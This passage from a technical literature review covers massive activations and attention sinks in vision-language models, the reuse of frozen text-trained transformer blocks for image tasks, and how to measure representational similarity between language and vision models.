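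Attention mostly supports the stricter count. Ngnawé and colleagues counted an image token as a sink if it received at least 30% of the attention that later text tokens gave to the image. In nine of the ten models, about 97% of runs with a massive activation had a sink, compared with under 1% of runs without one. The exception was Molmo2-8B, where 24% to 34% of runs with a massive activation had a sink. It typically has seven massive tokens per photograph, and at most three tokens can each receive 30% of the attention. Some of the fifteen other models had occasional sinks, so visual sinks don't always need massive activations. LLaVA-1.5-13B, for example, had one on 50 of 297 open-ended questions.

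### The same channels, but usually a deeper layer

In all ten models, one layer raises the image token's value from the tens to the thousands, and the value stays that high until the final layers. The same abrupt pattern occurs with text, but in nine of the ten models the jump happens in a deeper layer for images than for text.

Sun, Canziani and colleagues had shown that a step-up block adds roughly λ d cos² θ to a channel, where d is the number of channels, λ is an eigenvalue and θ is the angle between the token and a fixed direction. Their formula leaves out the SiLU function, so it gives the same result for a direction and its exact opposite. Ngnawé and colleagues keep SiLU and define the trigger direction as the unit vector u that maximises

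s · (w · h(u))

Here h(u) is the block's wide intermediate vector, w holds the weights that write to the channel, and s is +1 or −1, depending on the sign of the observed massive activation. Gradient ascent finds this vector using only the weights and that sign. Its cosine with the eigenvector is at least 0.999, so the simpler formula is accurate once the sign is known.

The formula also predicts the size of the massive activations. At layer 16 of Qwen3-8B, λ is 19.5 and d is 4,096, so the formula predicts about 79,900 for a perfectly aligned token. The real block writes 79,630. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the token that is about to become massive has a median cosine of 0.28 with the trigger direction, so the predicted value is 79,900 × 0.28², or about 6,260. The median value written was 6,092. The closest other image token has a cosine of 0.02, for which the formula predicts about 32.

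Visual training hardly changes this block. The trigger directions computed from a base model and from the vision-language models built on it have cosine similarities of 0.938 to 0.999, and models with the same base use the same layer for images. Models don't seem to use the block for ordinary text. Over 100 text prompts, layer 16 of Qwen3-8B never added more than 6.9 to the channel at any token after the first.

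To see what visual training contributes, Ngnawé and colleagues fed the adapted image vectors into the text-only base of each of the ten affected models. In nine cases, the base didn't produce a massive activation at the token where the vision-language model does. The researchers then gave the base the vision-language model's hidden states from just before the step-up layer. In seven of the nine cases, it now produced a massive activation at the same token, on 66% to 100% of the images where the vision-language model had one. The rate was 42% with hidden states from Qwen3-VL-32B and zero with those from InternVL3.5-38B, though the zero is based on three images.

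This is good evidence that the base model can already write the value, and that visual training changes the earlier layers so that an image token arrives with the right direction. It also supports a shared mechanism more strongly than the comparison with separate image encoders could, because the same kind of feed-forward amplifier writes to the same channel, though in different layers for text and images.

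The image layers are also about as deep as the layers where large values start in vision transformers. Apart from Pixtral's, they are 47% to 69% of the way through the network, compared with roughly 40% to 65% in image encoders. Kim and colleagues' explanation, that a network needs several layers to find an uninformative patch, could apply here too. But text training had already determined which layers could produce massive values, so the similar depth may be a coincidence.

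### Why a word and an image token set it off differently

The first text token needs only a small norm to become massive in most of the ten models. Ngnawé and colleagues placed single vectors at the start of the sequence and checked whether they became massive at the text layer. These are the results for Qwen3-VL-4B:

| Vector in first position | Norm | Became massive |
|---|---|---|
| Every token in the vocabulary | 1.1 | 100% |
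| Random vectors | 1.1 | 100% |
| Random vectors, enlarged | 39.6 | 0.6% |
| Image tokens | 39.6 | 0.5% |
| Image tokens, shrunk | 1.1 | 100% |
| Text vectors, enlarged | 39.6 | 3.0% |

This happens because each layer adds its output to the hidden state. By the time a first token reaches the text step-up block, earlier blocks have added a vector with a norm of 20 to 34. A starting vector with a norm of 1.1 barely changes the sum, which has a cosine of 0.88 with that block's trigger direction. This is why almost any word becomes massive in first position. A starting vector with a norm of 39.6 mostly keeps its own direction.

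However, norm is only part of the explanation. In four of the ten models, random vectors with the same norm as image tokens also became massive on 89% to 98% of attempts, while real image tokens did so on at most 8.3%. In these models, the direction of the image tokens must therefore help keep them from becoming massive. InternVL3.5-14B and Pixtral-12B are exceptions for a different reason, because even short random vectors rarely or never became massive at their text layers.

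In a normal sequence, image tokens come later and mix with other tokens through attention. They become massive only if this processing turns them towards the trigger direction of the image layer. In eight of the ten models, the cosine between the image tokens and this direction stays near zero until one or two layers before the image layer.

The massive text token helps make this possible. In most models, the image token that will become massive gives the text token 5% to 33% of its attention before the text layer and 51% to 79% after it. When Ngnawé and colleagues blocked this attention, the visual massive activation disappeared on 75% to 100% of images in most models. The attention went instead to other image tokens, whose value vectors were 1.9 to 6.5 times as long. Their contributions overwrote the token's state.

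The text sink keeps the image token from mixing with the others until it reaches the step-up block. This resembles the idea that sinks in language models reduce mixing between ordinary tokens. The visual massive activation therefore depends on the textual one, a dependence that doesn't exist in a separate image encoder.

### Which image tokens become massive

The image tokens that become massive tend to have little in common with the rest of the image. Ngnawé and colleagues measured this before the language model's first layer. If x_i is an image token and m is the average of all the others, its "shared part" is

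p_i = x_i · m / |m|

A token has a small shared part if its vector is short or points away from the average. In nine models, the token that later became massive had a shared part in the lowest tenth on 43% to 97% of the relevant photographs, compared with the 10% expected by chance. In InternVL3.5-38B, this was true on all five relevant photographs.

Being in the background is a much weaker predictor of which token becomes massive. The background covers 60% to 75% of the image tokens, and the massive token was there 12 to 24 percentage points more often than a random token would be. Ngnawé and colleagues found that knowing a token was in the background added little once they knew it was in the lowest tenth. In one photograph, two patches showed plain sky, but only the one that shared least with the image became massive.

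This seems to contradict the results for DINOv2, where high-norm patches were unusually similar to their neighbours. However, Darcet and colleagues compared patches before the encoder's first attention block, while Ngnawé and colleagues compared tokens after the whole encoder and the adapter. If an encoder overwrites a redundant patch, the patch could start out like its neighbours and end up unlike every other token. One could test this by checking whether the same patches have high norms in the encoder and massive activations in the language model.

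Having a small shared part makes a token a candidate for a massive activation, but later layers determine which candidate gets one. Ngnawé and colleagues swapped the hidden state of the token that would become massive with another token's. In models other than InternVL3.5-38B, the massive activation moved with the state on 11% to 100% of images when they swapped the states at the input, and on 63% to 100% when they swapped them one layer before the step-up.

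Shrinking all the tokens in one quarter of the image to a tenth of their length drew the massive activation into that quarter on 33% to 79% of images in six models, compared with 9% to 19% without the change. Shrinking tokens didn't have this effect in Qwen2.5-VL-32B or Pixtral-12B, where the tokens that develop massive activations aren't unusually short to begin with.

### Small changes to the image

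A language model's massive activation at the first token hardly depends on the text, but the visual ones are easy to create or move. Ngnawé and colleagues tested each model on 200 questions, applying six common distortions to the images, such as noise, blur and JPEG compression. The distortions created a visual massive activation 3,152 times and removed one 476 times. About half of the undistorted runs had none, so the distortions created one in roughly half of the cases that lacked one and removed one in fewer than a tenth of the cases that had one.

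Distorting images can change which ones produce a massive activation, even when the overall rate barely changes. Brightening the images for Qwen3-VL-32B lowered the rate only from 41% to 39%, but 39 questions gained a massive activation and 43 lost one. In the three Qwen3-VL models that have massive activations, when a run had one both before and after distortion, it moved to another token in at least 85% of cases. The positions were much more stable in Qwen2.5-VL-32B and Pixtral-12B.

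Almost invisible changes to an image can create or remove a massive activation. Ngnawé and colleagues searched for small pixel changes that raised or lowered an image token's alignment with the trigger direction. Changing each colour value by at most 1 on the usual 0 to 255 scale created a massive activation on 53% to 100% of eligible images in eight models. Changes of the same size removed one on at least 95% of eligible images in nine models.

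In one example, the highest ratio to the median rose from 204 to 19,628, but the model still answered "cheese". Across the attacks, 93% to 100% of yes-or-no answers stayed the same. Ordinary distortions changed more answers, leaving 73.5% to 96.5% the same, but they also remove visible detail.

The quadratic formula helps explain this sensitivity, since doubling a token's cosine with the trigger direction quadruples the value the block writes. A small change can also make a different candidate align best with it. On up to 35 of 200 questions, even switching between two implementations of the same attention calculation changed whether a massive activation appeared.

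### What happens when researchers remove them

Removing the visual massive activations does little harm in most models. Ngnawé and colleagues prevented them by removing the trigger component from every image token just before it entered the feed-forward block:

x′ = x − (t · x) t

where t is the trigger direction. This eliminated massive activations on ordinary images in six models and made them 45% to 81% less common in the other four. Removing a random direction had no such effect.

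In eight of the ten models, 1,599 of 1,600 yes-or-no answers stayed the same. Accuracy on open-ended questions changed by at most 0.6 percentage points, and captions scored about the same. LLaMA2-7B, by contrast, broke down completely when Sun and colleagues zeroed its massive activations, but their experiment removed the activations at the first text token, and this experiment leaves those in place. If the text token still supplies the sink and the constant vector, the model may not need a second source for them.

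The yes-or-no questions are also an insensitive test. Zeroing everything that the feed-forward block reads from the image tokens left a median of 99% of the answers unchanged. Since losing the block's whole output for the image has so little effect, losing one component of its input could hardly affect the answers detectably. The open-ended questions and captions are more informative.

In the remaining two models, Molmo2-8B and Pixtral-12B, 53% and 13% of captions stayed exactly the same, compared with 88% and 63% after removing a random direction. The new captions weren't worse. Pixtral's caption score rose, and its accuracy on open-ended questions rose by 2.6 points. Visual massive activations affect what these two models write, but these results don't suggest that they make the output more accurate.

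### Visual attention sinks

Zhang, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen*, started from attention instead of large values. They tested ten vision-language models on questions about small details in large images. They counted an image token as a sink if it lay outside the object the question was about and received at least 100 times the attention it would get if attention within the image were spread evenly.

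In seven of the ten models, sinks received 24% to 81% of the attention within the image at the layer where they were strongest. In the other three, they received at most 12%.

The sinks' keys point in a similar direction. Zhang and colleagues subtracted the average image key and measured the cosine between each token's key and the key of the text sink. This cosine separated sinks from other image tokens almost perfectly in all seven models, while the hidden-state norm did so in only some. The earlier argument about normalisation predicts this result for massive tokens, because the same channels dominate the image token and the text token.

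The key's direction also causes the attention. Zhang and colleagues edited keys at a single layer in four models. Removing the component along the text sink's key reduced the sinks' share of the image attention to zero. Giving the text sink's key to eight random image tokens raised their combined share to 91–97%.

Removing the sinks throughout these four models returned the attention to the text sink instead of spreading it over the rest of the image. Accuracy changed by at most 3 points. At the layer where the sinks were strongest, they had held 29% to 77% of the attention within the image but contributed only 3% to 16% of the length of the attention output. Their value vectors were less than a tenth as long as a typical image token's and pointed in much the same direction as the text sink's. This fits the idea that attending to a sink lets a head add almost nothing to the output. It also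 explains why losing the visual massive activations matters so little, since the text sink can do the same job.

The sinks do make attention maps misleading. In these four models, the most-attended image token was never on the object in question before the edit. After the edit, it was on the object in 16% to 72% of images, even though the object received no more attention than before.

Song and Yoo (2026), in *SAGE*, also found that attention in early and late layers settles on the same image regions whatever the question, while attention in the middle layers varies with the question. But they count the top 5% of image tokens by attention as sinks. Some tokens always meet this definition, so their results can't show which models have sinks in the stricter sense.

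The other three of the seven models are Gemma-4 models, which work differently. In most of their layers, a token can attend only to a limited number of earlier tokens, and the question is too far from the text sink to attend to it. A few image tokens become sinks instead. Their hidden states have ordinary norms, so they probably don't have massive activations. Their value vectors also have ordinary lengths and supply most of the attention output in these layers. When Zhang and colleagues shrank the images so that the question could reach the text before the image, a third to a half of the question's attention moved back to that text.

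### What the base decides and what the visual training decides

The two studies agree on which models are affected. They have five models in common, although Zhang and colleagues used the "Thinking" versions of Qwen3-VL, which reason at length before answering:

| Model | Photographs with a massive activation (Ngnawé and colleagues) | Share of image attention held by sinks (Zhang and colleagues) |
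|---|---|---|
| Pixtral-12B | 99.7% | 76% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 75.3% | 73% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 61.7% | 24% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 12.7% | 66% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 0% | 12% |

The amounts agree less well, especially for Qwen3-VL-8B. The two columns measure different things, and the larger images in the second study may contain more candidates. Image size also affects which models count as having sinks. On two sets of even larger images, the share in Qwen3-VL-2B rose to 17% and 20%, above the 15% threshold that Zhang and colleagues use to separate the two groups.

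Zhang and colleagues conclude that the language model largely determines whether visual sinks form. Their clearest evidence comes from two models with the same vision encoder. Sinks received 2% of the image attention in InternVL3-8B, which uses Qwen2.5, and 24% in InternVL3.5-8B, which uses Qwen3. The encoder is therefore unlikely to explain the difference, but the models come from different releases, so their visual training may also differ.

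The larger survey partly supports this conclusion. Five of the 18 bases have more than one vision-language model in the sample, and for each of the five, either all of those models have visual massive activations or none do. The visual training has a large effect on how often they appear. Among the three models built on Qwen3-8B, the rate ranges from 12.7% to 100% of photographs. A base's family does not reliably predict whether they appear. Qwen2.5-VL has them with 32 billion parameters but not with 3, 7 or 72 billion.

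Ngnawé and colleagues also tried to predict from the base language model alone whether a vision-language model would have visual massive activations. Among the first 13 bases they examined, those whose vision-language models had these activations shared two traits: they wrote their text massive activations at layer 5 or 6, and they had a middle layer that could write especially large values. Rules based on each trait correctly predicted that InternVL3.5-1B would have no visual massive activations, but wrongly predicted that InternVL3-14B would have them.

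LLaVA-OneVision-7B gives the most direct evidence that visual training can stop image tokens from triggering massive activations. Its text-only base, Qwen2-7B, already has a block that can write these activations, and it did so in image tokens on 85% of images when given the image vectors from the adapter. LLaVA-OneVision-7B never did, because visual training had altered its early layers, which turned those tokens away from the trigger direction.

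## Can transformer blocks trained on text process images?

The vision-language models in the previous section were all trained on images. A stricter test of reuse freezes a transformer's text-trained weights and trains only the parts around them. Transformers frozen this way classify images better than frozen transformers with random weights, but worse than transformers whose weights are all trained on the task. Adding a single frozen language-model block to a vision transformer raises its accuracy by about one percentage point, and researchers disagree about why.

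Such a gain could have several causes. The text-trained weights may contain useful structure, such as ways of comparing and combining tokens. They may instead have a good scale, which keeps signals and gradients from vanishing or exploding. The extra layers may also help regardless of their weights, because they add capacity. Comparing the text-trained block with a frozen random block of the same shape controls for capacity. Giving the random block the same weight statistics as the trained one also controls for scale.

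### A frozen GPT-2

In *Pretrained Transformers as Universal Computation Engines* (2021), Lu, Abbeel and colleagues froze the attention and feed-forward weights of GPT-2. They trained a new linear input layer, a linear output layer that reads the last token, the position vectors, and the scales and offsets of LayerNorm. The trained parts make up about 0.086% of the 12-layer model's parameters. Tokens exchange information only in the frozen attention blocks, so any comparison between image patches relies on weights learned from text.

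On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, a frozen 36-layer GPT-2 reached 72.1% accuracy. A transformer trained entirely on the task reached 70.3%, but it had only 3 layers because deeper ones were hard to train. Lu and colleagues also compared frozen 12-layer models with different weights, on CIFAR-10 and on the handwritten digits of MNIST:

| Frozen weights | CIFAR-10 | MNIST |
|---|---|---|
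| Trained on text (GPT-2) | 68.2% | 98.0% |
| Random | 61.7% | 91.7% |
| Random, with GPT-2's mean and standard deviation in each layer | 56.5% | 97.2% |
| Trained to recall strings of bits | 62.6% | 97.8% |
| Trained on images (a vision transformer) | 72.5% | 97.8% |

Training on text added 6.5 points on CIFAR-10, and training on images added another 4.3. Copying GPT-2's weight statistics lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy, so the scale of the weights alone doesn't seem to explain the gain from text there. On MNIST, however, copying them recovered most of the gain, and on the bit-recall task it raised accuracy from 75.8% to 100%, the same as GPT-2. The explanation may therefore depend on the task.

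Much of the accuracy also comes from the few parameters that are trained. When Lu and colleagues trained only the output layer of the frozen GPT-2, CIFAR-10 accuracy was 25%. Training the LayerNorm parameters as well raised it to 54%.

### The learning-rate objection

Rothermel, Li and colleagues (2021) showed in *Don't Sweep your Learning Rate under the Rug* that the comparison between mostly frozen and fully trained models depended on the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. Lu and colleagues had used 0.001 for nearly every task, which is close to the rate at which training all of GPT-2's weights fails. A mostly frozen model can still be trained at that rate.

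Rothermel and colleagues tried rates from 0.000001 to 0.01, chose the best one for each version on separate validation images, and averaged three runs. The results below are for the 12-layer GPT-2 design. The third column is a harder version of CIFAR-10 in which each token is a single grey pixel:

| Version | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, one pixel per token | MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen, random | 61.8% | 44.2% | 98.0% |
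| Frozen, trained on text | 66.3% | 54.7% | 98.5% |
| All weights trained, from random | 77.8% | 62.0% | 98.7% |
| All weights trained, from text | 77.7% | 67.8% | 99.0% |

On CIFAR-10, freezing a language model lowers accuracy by more than 11 points compared with full training, which contradicts the claim that the two match. Lu and colleagues got only 32.9% when they trained all the weights of the text-trained GPT-2 without adjusting the learning rate. With an adjusted learning rate, the same training reaches 77.7%.

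In a frozen model, text-trained weights still outperform random ones by 4.5 points on CIFAR-10 and 10.5 points on the one-pixel version. On MNIST, however, the advantage shrinks from 6.3 points to 0.5, because a better learning rate helped the random model about as much as copying GPT-2's statistics had. Rothermel and colleagues didn't repeat the experiment with copied statistics, so the best evidence against the scale explanation still comes from a single learning rate.

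When all the weights are trained, starting from a text-pretrained model makes no difference on CIFAR-10 but adds 5.8 points on the one-pixel version. That version has 1,024 tokens per image instead of 64, so the model must combine information across a much longer sequence, which may be why pretraining on text helps.

### One frozen block in a vision transformer

Pang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Frozen Transformers in Language Models Are Effective Visual Encoder Layers*, reused only the last transformer block of LLaMA-7B. They froze it and placed it between a vision transformer's last block and its classifier. A trainable linear layer on each side converts between the two models' vector sizes. They also removed the causal mask and LLaMA's position information, so the LLaMA block processes all the patches at once.

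They trained the vision transformer from scratch around this block. ImageNet accuracy rose from 72.1% to 73.2% for a tiny model, from 80.1% to 80.7% for ViT-S, and from 80.6% to 81.7% for ViT-B. On ImageNet-A, a collection of photographs that classifiers often mislabel, ViT-B improved from 23.4% to 26.9%.

The block also helped on video and on point clouds, which represent objects as sets of points in space. Accuracy at recognising actions in video rose from 64.7% to 65.9% with ViT-S. On point clouds of scanned objects with background clutter, accuracy rose from 87.4% to 88.0%. On a second point-cloud test, accuracy fell from 92.67% to 92.42% when each object had 1,000 points, but rose from 93.19% to 93.56% with 8,000.

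Pang and colleagues compared several additions to ViT-S to find out where the gain came from:

| Addition to ViT-S | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 80.1% |
| Frozen LLaMA block | 80.7% |
| The two linear layers with a GELU and LayerNorm between them, but no block | 80.4% |
| LLaMA block, trained with the rest | 78.9% |
| Random block, trained with the rest | 76.9% |

The version without a block has as many trainable parameters as the one with the frozen block, and it achieves half the gain. The remaining 0.3 points correspond to 150 of the 50,000 validation images. Pang and colleagues report one figure for each version and don't give the variation between training runs, so this difference alone is weak evidence that the block itself helps. Results on other tasks add support, because the extra linear layers without the block often made the model worse. On the cluttered objects, they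 lowered accuracy from 87.4% to 86.5%.

The random block is a poor control for the frozen one because its weights didn't come from text and also changed during training. A LLaMA layer has roughly 200 million parameters, about nine times as many as ViT-S, so training one on ImageNet risks overfitting. It is fairer to compare the two blocks that were trained with the rest of the model. Of these, the one that started from text-trained weights scored 2 points higher, though the gain could come from either the structure of those weights or their scale. The experiments lack a frozen random block, which would be a better control for the frozen text-trained one.

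In shorter training runs, Pang and colleagues also found that blocks from OPT language models with 125 and 350 million parameters lowered accuracy from 75.3% to about 71.6%, while blocks from models with at least 1.3 billion parameters raised it. But training with blocks from the two small models failed at the normal learning rate, so Pang and colleagues used a lower one for those models. Given the reply to Lu and colleagues, model size may not explain the whole drop.

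### Does the block filter information?

Pang and colleagues propose the information-filtering hypothesis, which holds that the frozen block picks out informative patches and amplifies their effect on the prediction. To test it, they scored each patch by the length of its vector after subtracting the average patch vector, and separately by a measure based on Fourier transforms. High-scoring patches matched the outlines of objects better in models with the LLaMA block than in ordinary vision transformers.

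This evidence has a gap, because the classifier reads only the [CLS] token. If F is the processing after the attention weights w_v have combined the patches z_v, then, leaving out [CLS]'s own input, the final [CLS] vector is

F(Σ_v w_v z_v)

Pang and colleagues suggest that it behaves as though it were proportional to

Σ_v w_v F(z_v)

In the second expression, a patch whose vector F lengthens has more influence on the result. The two expressions are equal if F is linear, but the LLaMA block includes normalisation and a nonlinear feed-forward block. A long vector doesn't always mean that the patch is informative. In DINOv2, the longest vectors mostly come from patches of plain background.

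The patches also matched the objects better at the first added linear layer, before they reached the frozen block, so the vision transformer itself must have learned something different. This suggests that the block matters during training.

Bai, Xiong and colleagues (2025) develop this explanation in *Frozen Language Models Are Gradient Coherence Rectifiers in Vision Transformers*. They attribute the gain to more consistent gradients, and use language-model blocks to provide additional paths for gradients during training. The resulting vision transformer performs better even though it runs without the blocks afterwards, so the blocks can't be filtering patches at test time. They might still filter patches in the models of Pang and colleagues, which keep the block and have learned to work with it.

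Bai and colleagues found that gains tended to be larger when the inserted block's representations resembled those of the neighbouring vision block. This suggests that the gains come from learned structure rather than scale, although similar representations could also make the combined network easier to train.

Later attempts to use frozen blocks have had mixed results. In *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training*, Gowda, Jain and colleagues (2026) placed one between an image encoder and its classifier. With ResNet18, a convolutional network, accuracy fell from 94.8% to 93.4% on CIFAR-10 and from 77.0% to 74.1% on CIFAR-100, but rose from 58.7% to 60.0% on TinyImageNet. The gains were larger on images with misleading backgrounds or other shortcuts. However, Gowda and colleagues used a different optimiser to train the versions with the block (AdamW instead of SGD), so the block may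 not be responsible for the losses or the gains.

Kuzucu, Naeem and colleagues (2025) argue in *Language-Unlocked ViT (LUViT)* that just attaching a language-model block often fails to make full use of it, and that fine-tuning it is unstable. They attribute these problems to the mismatch between training on text and training on images. This fits the drop to 78.9% when Pang and colleagues fine-tuned the LLaMA block.

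### Text-trained weights as a starting point

Luo and Shen (2026), in *Language-Pretraining-Induced Bias*, report larger gains from using text-trained weights to initialise a whole image classifier. Each cell gives test accuracy when training starts from random weights and then from text-trained ones:

| Model | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 86.0% → 87.1% | 58.0% → 60.4% | 66.5% → 68.8% |
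| Llama-3.2-1B | 79.7% → 89.4% | 49.3% → 64.7% | 64.0% → 67.7% |

They trained both versions at the same learning rate, 0.001, so Rothermel and colleagues' objection may apply here too. Llama with random weights did much worse on CIFAR-10 than the smaller GPT-2 with random weights, which suggests that it trained badly. Part of Llama's 9.7-point gain could therefore come from text-trained weights being easier to optimise.

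Another experiment supports the same conclusion. Luo and Shen assigned CIFAR-10 images to classes at random and trained GPT-2 to memorise the labels. Training accuracy reached 93.9% when the model started from text-trained weights, but only 34.2% when it started from random ones. The labels were unrelated to the images, so knowledge about objects can't explain the difference.

They also found that GPT-2, which was trained on text, has more unusually large weights than a model of the same design trained on images. Copying only the mean and standard deviation of the weights, as Lu and colleagues did, doesn't reproduce these extremes. Shuffling the entries within each text-trained matrix would control for scale better, because it keeps every value but destroys the learned arrangement.

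Text-trained weights don't always help when the model learns from captions. *GIT* (2022), on a model that writes text about images, found that starting the part that writes the text from such weights worked no better than starting from random ones, and sometimes worse. *Let ViT Speak* (2026) reports that starting an image encoder from the language model Qwen3-0.6B didn't improve its visual features after training on a billion samples. The paper suggests that a pretrained language model can predict much of a caption from the preceding words, so training does less to make it use the image.

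The useful structure may not be specific to language either. *Can You Learn to See Without Images?* (2025) trained vision transformers on sequences of matching brackets of 64 types before training them on images. This improved their accuracy on images more than starting from weights designed to produce structured attention patterns did. Brackets contain no facts about the world, but matching them requires a model to relate distant tokens. A direct comparison would train one copy of a vision transformer on text and another on an equal amount of brackets, then train both on the same images.

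### Which explanations remain

| Control | What it tests | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Trainable layers without the block | Extra trainable parameters | They give half of the LLaMA block's gain on ImageNet (Pang and colleagues) |
| Frozen random weights in the same design | Capacity | GPT-2's weights are 4.5 points better on CIFAR-10 (Rothermel and colleagues) |
| Random weights with GPT-2's mean and standard deviation | Overall scale | GPT-2's weights are 11.7 points better on CIFAR-10, at one learning rate (Lu and colleagues) |
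| Shuffled text-trained weights | Scale, including extreme weights | Apparently untested on images |

Capacity can't explain the gain from a whole frozen GPT-2, and learned structure is the most likely reason for at least part of it. The evidence for learned structure is weaker for a single LLaMA block, because nobody seems to have compared it with a frozen random block of the same size. When all the weights are trained, easier optimisation probably explains much of the advantage on small image datasets.

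### From images to text

There is much less evidence on reuse in the other direction. Lu and colleagues tested their frozen vision transformer on ListOps, a task that involves computing the result of nested operations on lists of digits. It scored 37.4%, compared with 38.4% for GPT-2 and 34.3% for random weights. But Rothermel and colleagues found that the code cut off long sequences and left out closing brackets, so these scores are weak evidence of how well image-trained weights handle symbols.

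*ViLT* (2021) used vision-transformer weights to initialise layers that process words and image patches together. It then trained those layers on both, so it doesn't test whether image-trained weights can process text without further training.

*Procedural Core* applied its method for initialising vision transformers to language models with 124 million parameters. These models predicted both text and code better than models with default starting weights. The method worked in both domains, but it needed separate starting weights for each because the architectures were different.

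### Do the massive activations come along?

No study seems to have checked whether a transplanted language-model block produces massive activations in image tokens. The block that Pang and colleagues used is unlikely to produce them, because it comes from the end of LLaMA-7B. In the closely related LLaMA2-7B, layer 2 produces the massive activations and a layer near the end removes them.

The frozen GPT-2 is a better candidate for massive activations because it includes every layer and keeps the causal mask. The first patch can attend only to itself, like the first token in a language model. But Lu and colleagues retrained the input layer and the LayerNorm scales, and either change could keep that patch's representation from pointing in the direction that triggers a massive activation.

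The closest evidence comes from Ngnawé and colleagues, who tested text-only base models on image vectors. Only Pixtral-12B's base model produced a massive activation at the expected image token. Pixtral-12B uses the same layer to produce massive activations for text and images. Qwen3-4B produced them from image vectors only after visual training, which changed each layer's weights by 14% to 28% of their overall size.

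To test this directly, researchers could insert layer 2 of LLaMA2-7B into a vision transformer, train the linear layers around it, and record the largest values it outputs. If massive activations appeared, researchers could remove the trigger direction from layer 2's input to see whether the image classifier depends on them.

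## Do language and image models learn the same neurons and representations?

Separately trained language and image models partly match in which things they represent as similar, though less closely than two models of the same kind do. The evidence for shared neurons is weaker, because much of it comes from pairs of models that started from the same weights. Whether frozen language-model blocks can process images is a separate question.

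### Comparing pictures with captions

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that neural networks converge on a shared statistical model of reality, whatever kind of data they learn from. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. Under the hypothesis, images and texts are like shadows of the same reality, and better models should represent more of that reality.

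Researchers can't match two models channel by channel, because the models may have different numbers of channels and have no reason to use them in the same order. Huh and colleagues compare neighbours instead. They give n images to one model and the matching captions to the other, then find each item's k nearest neighbours in each model. If A_i and B_i are the two sets of neighbours for item i, the mutual nearest-neighbour score is

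score = (1/n) Σ_i |A_i ∩ B_i| / k

Here is an invented example with five captioned pictures and k = 2:

| Item | Neighbours in the image model | Neighbours in the language model | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | Wolf, cat | Cat, car | 1 |
| Cat | Dog, wolf | Dog, wolf | 2 |
| Wolf | Dog, mountain | Dog, cat | 1 |
| Mountain | Wolf, car | Car, wolf | 2 |
| Car | Mountain, wolf | Mountain, dog | 1 |

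The models share 7 of 10 neighbours, so the score is 0.7. Two unrelated models would score k/(n − 1) on average, which is 0.5 here, so the score is only 0.2 above chance. The score also ignores how far away the neighbours are.

Huh and colleagues used k = 10 nearest neighbours and 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia. They represented each image by its [CLS] token and each caption by the average of its tokens, and kept the highest score from any pair of layers. Language models that were better at predicting text had representations more similar to those of the vision models. The scores only reached about 0.16, or 1.6 shared neighbours out of 10, compared with 0.01 by chance. Huh and colleagues left open whether the gap between 0.16 and a perfect score of 1 is noise or a real difference.

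### How massive activations distort the comparison

Neighbours usually depend on cosine similarity, which a single massive activation can dominate, as the large channels in diffusion transformers do. Suppose two 4,096-channel vectors both have 2,600 in one channel and unrelated values of about 0.5 or −0.5 in the others. The other channels add only about 1,024 to each vector's squared length, and their products mostly cancel, so the cosine is

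2,600² / (2,600² + 1,024) ≈ 0.9998

The two vectors look nearly identical even though they share only one number. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, call channels that have this effect "rogue dimensions" and argue that they obscure the quality of language models' representations.

A large value does less damage to the ranking of neighbours if it is exactly the same for every item. If x and y are the remaining channels of two items, the cosine is then roughly

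1 − |x − y|² / (2 × 2,600²)

All the cosines are close to 1, but the items still rank by their distance in the other channels.

Averaging over a caption's tokens makes the large value vary with the caption's length. If only the first token has a massive activation, its contribution to the average is 260 in a 10-token caption, 130 in a 20-token caption and 65 in a 40-token caption. If the other channels still average about 0.5 in magnitude, the 20-token caption has a cosine similarity of 0.96 with an unrelated 10-token caption, but only 0.92 with a related 40-token caption whose other channels have a cosine similarity of 0.5 with its own. Short captions would therefore become neighbours of nearly every other caption, related or not.

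Another common measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), has a similar weakness. It makes a table of similarities between all pairs of items for each model, centres both tables, and takes the cosine between them:

CKA = Σ_ij K_ij L_ij / √(Σ_ij K_ij² · Σ_ij L_ij²)

CKA subtracts each channel's mean, which leaves the variation around that mean. The largest activation in LLaMA2-7B had a standard deviation of 141. If the other 4,095 channels each had a size of 0.5, their combined length would be 32. A CKA comparison of first tokens would therefore mostly measure variation in that one channel.

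Standardising each channel, clipping extreme values or dropping the affected channels largely prevents a channel with very large values from distorting the similarities. Using a rank correlation across channels does too, because it compares the values' ranks instead of their sizes. Ranking the similarities afterwards, as the mutual nearest-neighbour score does, doesn't help because the large channel has already distorted them.

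Huh and colleagues clipped values above the 95th percentile for this reason. Murphy and Brostow (2026) found in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* that clipping raised average CKA in late layers from 0.76 to 0.88 among language models from different families. The extreme values had therefore obscured some of the similarity between models. They were probably outlier features, because Murphy and Brostow used the last token of each text, which rarely holds a massive activation.

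### Correcting for chance

Larger models can also seem more alike by chance. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) give two reasons in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. The CKA similarity of unrelated representations grows roughly with d/n, where d is the number of channels and n is the number of items, so wider models score higher. Deeper models also have more pairs of layers to compare, which raises the highest score among those pairs.

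To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the captions many times and record the best score over all pairs of layers after each shuffle. If τ is the 95th percentile of these scores, an observed score s becomes

s_cal = max((s − τ) / (1 − τ), 0)

They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between CKA and language ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for mutual nearest neighbours stayed near 0.85. Chance therefore explains much of the trend in CKA, but not the trend that Huh and colleagues found. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models converge on which items are close neighbours, but not on distances or overall geometry.

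In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) reply that this mixes up two differences. Mutual nearest neighbours is a local measure that ignores distances, while CKA is a global measure that depends on numerical similarities. To get a global measure that ignores distances, they connect all the items in each model by the shortest possible tree (a minimum spanning tree) and count the links the two trees share. This overlap also tended to increase with model ability after the correction for chance.

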